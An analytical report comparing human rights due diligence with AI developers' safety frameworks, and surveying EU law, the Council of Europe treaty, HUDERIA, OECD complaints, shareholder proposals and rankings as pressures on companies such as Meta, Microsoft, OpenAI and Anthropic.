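Google, Microsoft and Meta all belong to the Global Network Initiative, which has independent assessors check how its members protect free expression and privacy, especially when governments demand data or the removal of content. Meta reports that, in an assessment covering April 2022 to December 2024, the Initiative's board found the company had made "good faith efforts", with improvement over time. The assessment gives outsiders evidence beyond the company's own statements, but it would not cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a hiring tool that discriminates.

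Less human rights due diligence is visible at OpenAI and Anthropic. By the time Amnesty published OpenAI's reply to its May 2026 letter, neither company had pointed to a human rights policy or assessment. They may still have them, but both are much better known for their safety frameworks.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed. The frameworks differ in their details and the companies revise them often, but the basic procedure is similar. The developer decides in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous, tests the model for them, adds safeguards where necessary and decides whether to release the model.

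Meta outlines its own version in its human rights report. The company starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, which involve cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. It then works out how different people might misuse a model to cause them, and sets risk thresholds based on how much the model could help. After testing the model and adding safeguards, Meta assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

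Suppose the outcome is a small group making a chemical weapon. The developer would break the work into stages and test whether people get further with the model than without it. If they did, the developer might remove some of the training data or block certain requests, then test again. If the model still helped too much, the developer would not release it.

Unlike due diligence, the framework sets a limit on acceptable risk. A limit set before testing is harder to change afterwards to suit a launch date. But the framework sets limits for only a few harms and leaves out most of what due diligence covers.

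| | Human rights due diligence | Meta's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Harm to any human right | Catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons |
| Who is consulted | People at risk, or others who can speak credibly for them | Outside experts, as necessary |
| Supply chain and data workers | Included where harm is linked to the company's products | No step deals with them |
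| Public reporting | Enough for outsiders to judge the company's response | Meta has published the procedure |
| Remedy | Expected where the company caused or contributed to harm | No step deals with it |

The OECD found much the same gap more widely: other AI frameworks cover stakeholder engagement and remedy less fully than due diligence does.

Meta does consult the public about AI in other ways, such as the forums it has run with Stanford University on how AI agents should develop. Meta may learn from these forums what people in general want, but it is unlikely to learn what a teenager who has received dangerous advice from a chatbot could tell it.

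Companies can easily overlook the people who prepare training data if their due diligence starts with a finished model. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* includes the companies that supply and label data. Microsoft has a large programme for checking its suppliers, which numbered more than 16,000 in 108 countries in its 2025 financial year. Its human rights report gives about twice as many pages to sourcing as to responsible AI, perhaps because the report also serves as Microsoft's statement under supply-chain laws in Britain, Australia, Canada and Norway.

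Meta has published software that blurs or greys out disturbing images for content reviewers, and data labellers could benefit from the same protection. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) records that, further up the supply chain, Meta follows OECD guidance on sourcing minerals, but the index lists "no evidence" for land rights and for the free, prior and informed consent of communities.

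Microsoft's promise on remedy closely follows the Guiding Principles. In *Respect and promote human rights*, the company commits to providing access to remedy where it may have caused or contributed to harm. It also runs a phone and online service where people can report human rights concerns anonymously, at any hour and in several languages. This gives victims a way to complain, but it does not show that anyone has received compensation.

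### Why developers prefer their own frameworks

Meta says its framework concentrates on the most critical risks, and there is a good case for treating these separately. A human rights assessment relies heavily on talking to the people who might be harmed. A biological weapon might harm anyone, and finding out whether a model helps someone build one takes specialist testing rather than interviews.

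However, this is a reason to add capability tests to due diligence, not to skip due diligence. The right to life covers deaths from biological weapons, and the Guiding Principles allow a company to use the best available test for each harm. Even thorough weapons testing doesn't show whether a model discriminates against women who apply for jobs.

Meta ties its thresholds to how far a model could help carry out a particular threat, which is also easier for engineers to measure than effects on a broad right.

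Voluntary commitments also let companies try different approaches and use the same approach in countries with different laws, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains. But the Guiding Principles aren't binding either, and they apply in every country, so these advantages aren't a reason for a company to choose a safety framework over them.

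Outsiders infer other motives, such as a wish for speed. Microsoft's company-wide assessment ran over 2024 and 2025, and a developer can release several models in that time. Meta has announced that it is turning to AI to carry out risk assessments of new products and features. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), who work for the US privacy group EPIC, argue that AI is not suited to the task and see the move as an example of putting profit ahead of safety. A wish for faster reviews is a plausible explanation, but it need not mean that Meta is indifferent to the results.

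Legal exposure is another. If a developer published a finding that it had contributed to someone's injury, that person's lawyer would probably quote it in court. Both companies show signs of legal caution. Microsoft put lawyers in charge of its reviews of the Israeli military's use of its products, which can help a company keep its findings confidential. Meta's report carries a notice that nothing in it creates an obligation, legal or otherwise, to apply one service's policies to another. Yet both companies publish human rights reports, so legal risk may affect how much they disclose more than whether they do the work.

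Developers also keep more control when they write their own rules. Meta, for example, says it keeps risks "within acceptable levels", but it decides which levels are acceptable. Due diligence still leaves a company plenty of discretion, but the company doesn't choose the list of rights it considers.

### Combining the two approaches

BSR has tried to fit human rights work into AI companies' existing processes. Its *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025) lists eight guides for responsible-AI staff, on subjects including governance, consultation, disclosure and remedy. The third, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), explains how to build human rights methods into other assessments of generative AI and use them across an organisation. It also discusses the limits of human rights assessments for AI.

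For the company launching a chatbot for teenagers, this could mean adding questions to the form every product team already completes. The team would have to record who might be harmed, how badly, and which of those people it had spoken to. Human rights specialists could then spend their time on the most serious cases. Using the form would be much faster than commissioning a separate study for every launch.

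Microsoft already combines AI risk management with some human rights review. Its product teams use a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. When Microsoft's special review of high-risk uses finds a problem, the company says its human rights specialists "may also review the matter", so a serious case could go ahead without them. A combined process works only if the specialists see the serious cases and can delay a launch.

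Researchers have also begun to build tests to address the complaint about measurement. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, turned the Guiding Principles into a three-step method. The tester first chooses a task in a real setting where the model could harm people's rights. The tester then designs measures of how severe, widespread and likely the harm is, and finally interprets the results for each right.

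They tried it on five models, which wrote news articles about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. For the right of access to information, they looked for articles that repeated the claim without signalling that it was false, played it down or left it out, or denied it without evidence. For freedom of thought, the concern was a consistent political slant. Engineers can count failures like these and compare one model with another.

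The method does not produce a single score for a general-purpose model, because each use needs its own test. A developer would have to choose which uses to examine first and decide what failure rate is too high. Raman and colleagues leave out harm in the supply chain. Their measures also exclude whether anyone can undo the harm. They consider this when interpreting the results instead, because it depends on the organisation using the model. For example, a newspaper with careful editors may catch an error that a website publishing automatically would miss.

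HumRightsBench tests whether models can reason about human rights law. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic scenarios about the right to water and asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 to identify the issue, recall the relevant rule, apply it and propose remedies. Overall scores ranged from 34% to 58%, and scores on individual tasks ranged from under 3% to 77%. On the questions with fixed answers, the models did worst at identifying which obligation had been violated.

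Some of the errors may come from flaws in the test. Human rights lawyers and practitioners checked the questions, and their average ratings for accuracy ranged from 63% to 91%. A high score also would not show that a model is safe, since a model could answer every question about privacy law correctly and still reveal someone's address. But the results give companies reason to be cautious about handing their human rights assessments over to AI.

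### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

All of these approaches depend on companies keeping their word. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, labelling AI-made images and sound, and reporting on safety.

Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, Google 80%, and Meta and Amazon 67%. Apple, which did not join until July 2024, came last with 13%.

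A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without getting credit for it. This matters most for the security of model weights, because publishing the details could help thieves. The average there was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the 34% average on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, since a company that offers rewards for reports has good reason to advertise the rewards.

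The scores can also overstate companies' performance. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies with no image or audio models received the points automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Even a perfect score would not amount to due diligence, because none of the eight commitments includes remedy for people who have been harmed.

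Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on vague wording and the lack of a system for checking compliance. They recommend that companies make more precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, and report publicly on how they have met them. The same advice would improve the human rights reports. For example, Microsoft's promise to provide remedy would mean more if the company published how many people had asked for it and what they received.

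The newest pledge has some of the same problems. On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British foundation that hosts policy discussions, published a set of AI principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles convened in Scotland in September. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the principles call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, but do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The announcement describes no procedure for checking whether companies comply.

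It is unclear who has promised to follow them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The foundation's announcement mentions participants from these companies but does not call them signatories.

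## Which laws and pressures could make companies do it

A company that does not act on a voluntary pledge risks little more than embarrassment. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, is the law that comes closest to making the Guiding Principles compulsory for AI developers. EU lawmakers narrowed it in February 2026, and companies will not have to comply until July 2029.

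### The EU's due diligence directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now covers companies formed in the EU only if they have more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. It covers companies from outside the EU only if their turnover within the EU is above €1.5 billion, regardless of how many employees they have. The figures for a whole corporate group count, and a company must meet the thresholds two years in a row.

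Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have EU sales far above the threshold, so the law covers them. It may well cover OpenAI and Anthropic by 2029, depending on how much of their revenue comes from EU customers. Because the employee test applies only to European companies, a French developer with 3,000 staff would be exempt however much it sold, while an American rival of the same size would be covered once its EU sales were high enough.

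Companies covered by the directive must identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain includes business partners that help develop a product or service, so it should include firms that label training data and firms that make chips. Johnston's main example in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is the low-paid Kenyan workers who processed violent text for OpenAI. Johnston argues that due diligence laws around the world already cover some harms like this, but that many focus on physical goods and leave gaps for services.

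The chain is much shorter downstream, where it includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reads the definition as excluding what downstream partners do in connection with a company's services, and a model that customers use over the internet looks much more like a service than a product. If the tutoring firm that rents a model sells its pupils' conversations to advertisers, the developer would probably have no duty under the directive to act. The pupil who makes a nude picture of a classmate also falls outside the chain, because the pupil is not a business partner.

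The omission was deliberate. Sustainable Investor's *EU Council Narrows Scope of Supply Chain Due Diligence* reported that EU member states took the position during negotiations that the law should not cover harm from the use of products. Campaigners objected, and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* listed generative AI tools among the products whose sellers do not check how customers intend to use them.

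BSR suggested a way around the gap before the final amendments. It argued that designing an AI system is part of a company's own operations, which the directive covers without any limit on who is harmed. The amendments left the definition of the chain of activities unchanged, so the argument can still be made. On this reading, a developer would have to address a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and its own decision to let customers switch off the crisis-line feature. It would still not have to press the tutoring firm to stop selling data. The directive would then cover most harm that a developer causes and some that it contributes to, but very little downstream harm to which it is only directly linked.

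BSR's reading is plausible, but no court has ruled on it. The European Commission must publish its main guidelines by July 2027, and these could settle how far a developer's design choices count. Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) announced that the group had filed a submission on the directive with the Commission in July.

National supervisors could issue orders to a company that ignores the directive and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be €6 billion for a company with a turnover of €200 billion. Victims can claim full compensation where a company is liable under national law. But the amendments left the rules on liability to each country, so a victim's chances may depend on where the case is heard.

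### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems directly and already applies in part. Two of its requirements resemble due diligence, but they apply to different companies.

| | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
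| What they examine | One high-risk use of an AI system | The model itself |
| What they must do | Describe who could be harmed and how, plan human oversight and complaints, and notify the authorities | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

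Article 27 was originally due to apply from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a package of amendments, in force since July, moved the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and education to December 2027. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says the package also gives organisations more leeway in how they carry out the assessments.

Article 27 covers only some of the organisations that use high-risk AI. A state school that uses AI to grade pupils would have to do an assessment, but a private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants would not, even though the Act classes that use as high-risk. The developer of the underlying model has no duty under Article 27 in either case.

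The systemic-risk duties do bind developers, and the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. But the definition concerns harm that a very capable model could spread on a large scale. The code of practice that most large developers signed in 2025 concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have much more discretion over these. This is closer to a safety framework with legal force than to human rights due diligence. It does not require a developer to consult the people at risk or compensate anyone.

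The main argument for adding human rights duties for developers is that their customers cannot inspect the model. Marciniak (2026) makes a similar point about the workplace in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. An employer remains responsible for the AI it uses, but relying on a supplier's proprietary system can limit what the employer, its workers and regulators can inspect. Article 27 of the EU AI Act already lets an organisation rely on a supplier's assessment. If developers had to produce one, thousands of customers could start from it.

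One argument against a legal duty is that a developer would have to assess uses it has not chosen. It could write hundreds of pages about schools, hospitals and police forces and still know less about any of them than the customer does. Regulators also need a clear rule to impose fines, and due diligence sets no acceptable failure rate. Large developers would face overlapping duties under the directive. EU lawmakers have just spent a year reducing and delaying these burdens, so a broad new one has little chance for now.

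A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require developers to test for a short list of foreseeable harms, such as discrimination in hiring and dangerous advice to children, and give the results to their customers. Developers would not have to predict every use, and the school could use the results.

Where lawmakers can agree that a use is unacceptable, a ban is simpler. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes two bans that start on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans apply both to those who put such systems on the market and to those who use them. They protect the classmate in the nude picture much more strongly than the due diligence directive does.

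### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, and companies have duties only if those states impose them.

A state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty, the second option need not involve new legislation and can include voluntary measures. A government could therefore rely partly on the kind of company pledge that has proved hard to check. It must state its choice in a declaration, which critics can then quote.

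As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations on how parties will address private companies. Norway chose to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little to the law that developers selling in Europe already face.

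Twenty states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, have signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, as has the EU, but only the EU has ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

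Even then, the treaty would not help with the military cases, because it excludes national defence and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Other international law still applies to both.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has also published HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes the method as guidance with no legal effect, which governments and companies may use in whole or in part.

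The first is a context-based risk analysis. A team sets out what the system is for, who could be affected and what data it uses. It then looks for conditions in the system's sector, development and use that make harm more likely. For the chatbot aimed at teenagers, these might be the users' age, training data mostly in English and a lack of local staff to handle complaints. The team lists the possible harms and rates each by seriousness, reach, reversibility and probability. Finally, it decides whether to end the assessment there, go on to a fuller one or abandon the system. To help decide, it considers questions such as whether an existing service would solve the problem better. For teenagers in distress, a staffed helpline might be safer than a chatbot.

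The second element is consultation. The team decides which groups to involve and considers how its own background could limit what it notices. Engineers in their thirties, for example, would have to consider what they don't know about being fifteen in another country. The team then sets objectives, picks a method and carries out the consultation.

In the third element, the team uses what it has learned to examine how each harm could happen, then rates the harms again. It considers whether small effects add up over time or in combination with other systems. In the fourth, the team plans how to mitigate the harms, starting with the most severe and likely, and how to provide access to remedy where appropriate. The team repeats the process as the system and its surroundings change.

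Much of this matches due diligence, and HUDERIA takes its measure of severity partly from the Guiding Principles. But HUDERIA is weaker in that it makes consultation optional, whereas the Guiding Principles call for it. It also invites the team to weigh a system's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to proceed, while the Guiding Principles do not let benefits offset harm. HUDERIA does add a separate check on whether the use is compatible with human rights at all.

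HUDERIA is also easier to use for a system with a known purpose than for a general-purpose model. When the Council published the method in April 2026, it had not yet written the section on dividing roles and responsibilities across a system's life cycle, which would help most with general-purpose models. Microsoft may be a candidate to try HUDERIA, since it signed an agreement with the Council in October 2026 to cooperate on AI and responsible technological development (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*).

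### The United States and OECD complaints

Most of the leading developers are American, and the United States has no comprehensive law on supply chain due diligence, as Johnston notes. It did briefly have official guidance. In July 2024 the State Department published a profile on AI and human rights that showed how to use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework to meet the Guiding Principles. The profile used the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Engineers already knew these terms, so the profile could have brought human rights into a process that companies such as Microsoft were using.

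The profile has always been voluntary. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the profile is now in the department's archive of Biden-era material. Companies can still follow it, but it doesn't indicate what the current administration expects.

People harmed by an American company can still complain under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Each of the roughly 50 governments that follow the guidelines must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears these complaints. Anyone with a legitimate interest can file one, including a union or a campaign group. The office decides whether the complaint deserves further examination, offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end. It cannot fine the company or order it to pay compensation, and the company can refuse to take part.

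The most useful precedent is a complaint that Privacy International and other groups made to the British contact point in 2013 about Gamma International, a company that sold surveillance software. They alleged that Bahrain had used the software against activists. The contact point could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it criticised the company for lacking a human rights policy and adequate due diligence.

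Victims of AI harms often cannot prove what happened inside a customer's systems, but a complaint about the developer's due diligence can succeed without that proof. The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI should make such complaints easier to write, since it describes what developers should do. Even if a complaint succeeds, though, the victims may get only a published criticism.

### Shareholders

Investors have more direct access to a company's leaders. Under US rules, a shareholder with a modest stake can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. The vote is normally advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority, though most boards are reluctant to.

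Investors have filed proposals asking Alphabet and Meta for human rights assessments of their targeted advertising, and Amazon for a report on how it checks customers who buy its surveillance and cloud products. The boards opposed these proposals, typically replying that existing policies and reports were enough, and none passed. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal on human rights due diligence.

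The same level of shareholder support means different things at different companies, depending on who holds the votes. Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share and no founder with a majority, so their outside investors could pass a proposal if enough of them agreed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes through a special class of shares, so a proposal he votes against can get at most about 39%. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes.

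Founder control also makes it harder for investors to keep resubmitting a proposal. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, a company can leave out a proposal that has failed three times in five years if it last received less than 25% of the vote. At Meta, shareholders other than Zuckerberg hold about 39% of the votes, so a proposal he opposes needs about 64% of theirs to reach 25% of the total. In November 2025 the Commission's staff also stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals for that proxy season, which left companies freer to decide for themselves.

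Shareholders will also find it hard to move Anthropic by voting. Fortune reported that the company's October 2026 filing to go public gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors, through a single share held by a company they own. Those directors are elected by a trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Public shareholders could propose human rights due diligence, but they could not pass it without the founders. The founders and the trust could adopt it without waiting for a vote, so investors would do better to persuade them than to collect votes.

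A shareholder proposal that fails can still force the board to explain its position in public, and a large minority vote shows that people other than campaigners share the concern. The vote at Microsoft may have contributed to the company's later reforms on military customers, but so may the newspaper reports, the employee protests and the company's own investigation.

### Rankings and open letters

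Investors and campaigners need evidence that one company does worse than another. Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, provides some of this evidence by scoring large technology and telecoms companies on what they publish about governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Its researchers check each company's documents against a fixed set of indicators and give the company a chance to respond before they finalise the scores. One indicator is whether a company assesses the human rights impact of its algorithms.

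Ranking Digital Rights' 2022 scorecard covered 14 technology companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Twitter got the top score, 56%. The scores depended on published policies, and later that year Elon Musk bought Twitter and cut much of the staff who carried out its policies. A ranking can embarrass a company into publishing a policy, but finding out whether the company follows it takes other evidence.

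The most recent public appeal came on 2 October 2026, when 80 civil society organisations, academics, technologists and other experts endorsed an open letter from MAP-AI, a project run jointly by the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi. The letter asks leading AI companies to commit to the Guiding Principles or, if they already have, to implement them more deeply. It also asks governments to base their AI rules on international human rights law and to involve independent experts in writing them.

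The letter's signatories want several overlapping initiatives rather than a comprehensive AI treaty or a single global regulator. The UN would build agreement on a basic set of issues, and the international AI summits would hold companies and governments to their commitments. This is more realistic than waiting for one treaty, given how few states have ratified the Council of Europe's. It also suits companies that would rather avoid binding rules, some of the largest of which belong to the Global Network Initiative. There is no penalty for ignoring the letter, so its effect on a developer will depend on whether governments, investors or customers take up its requests.
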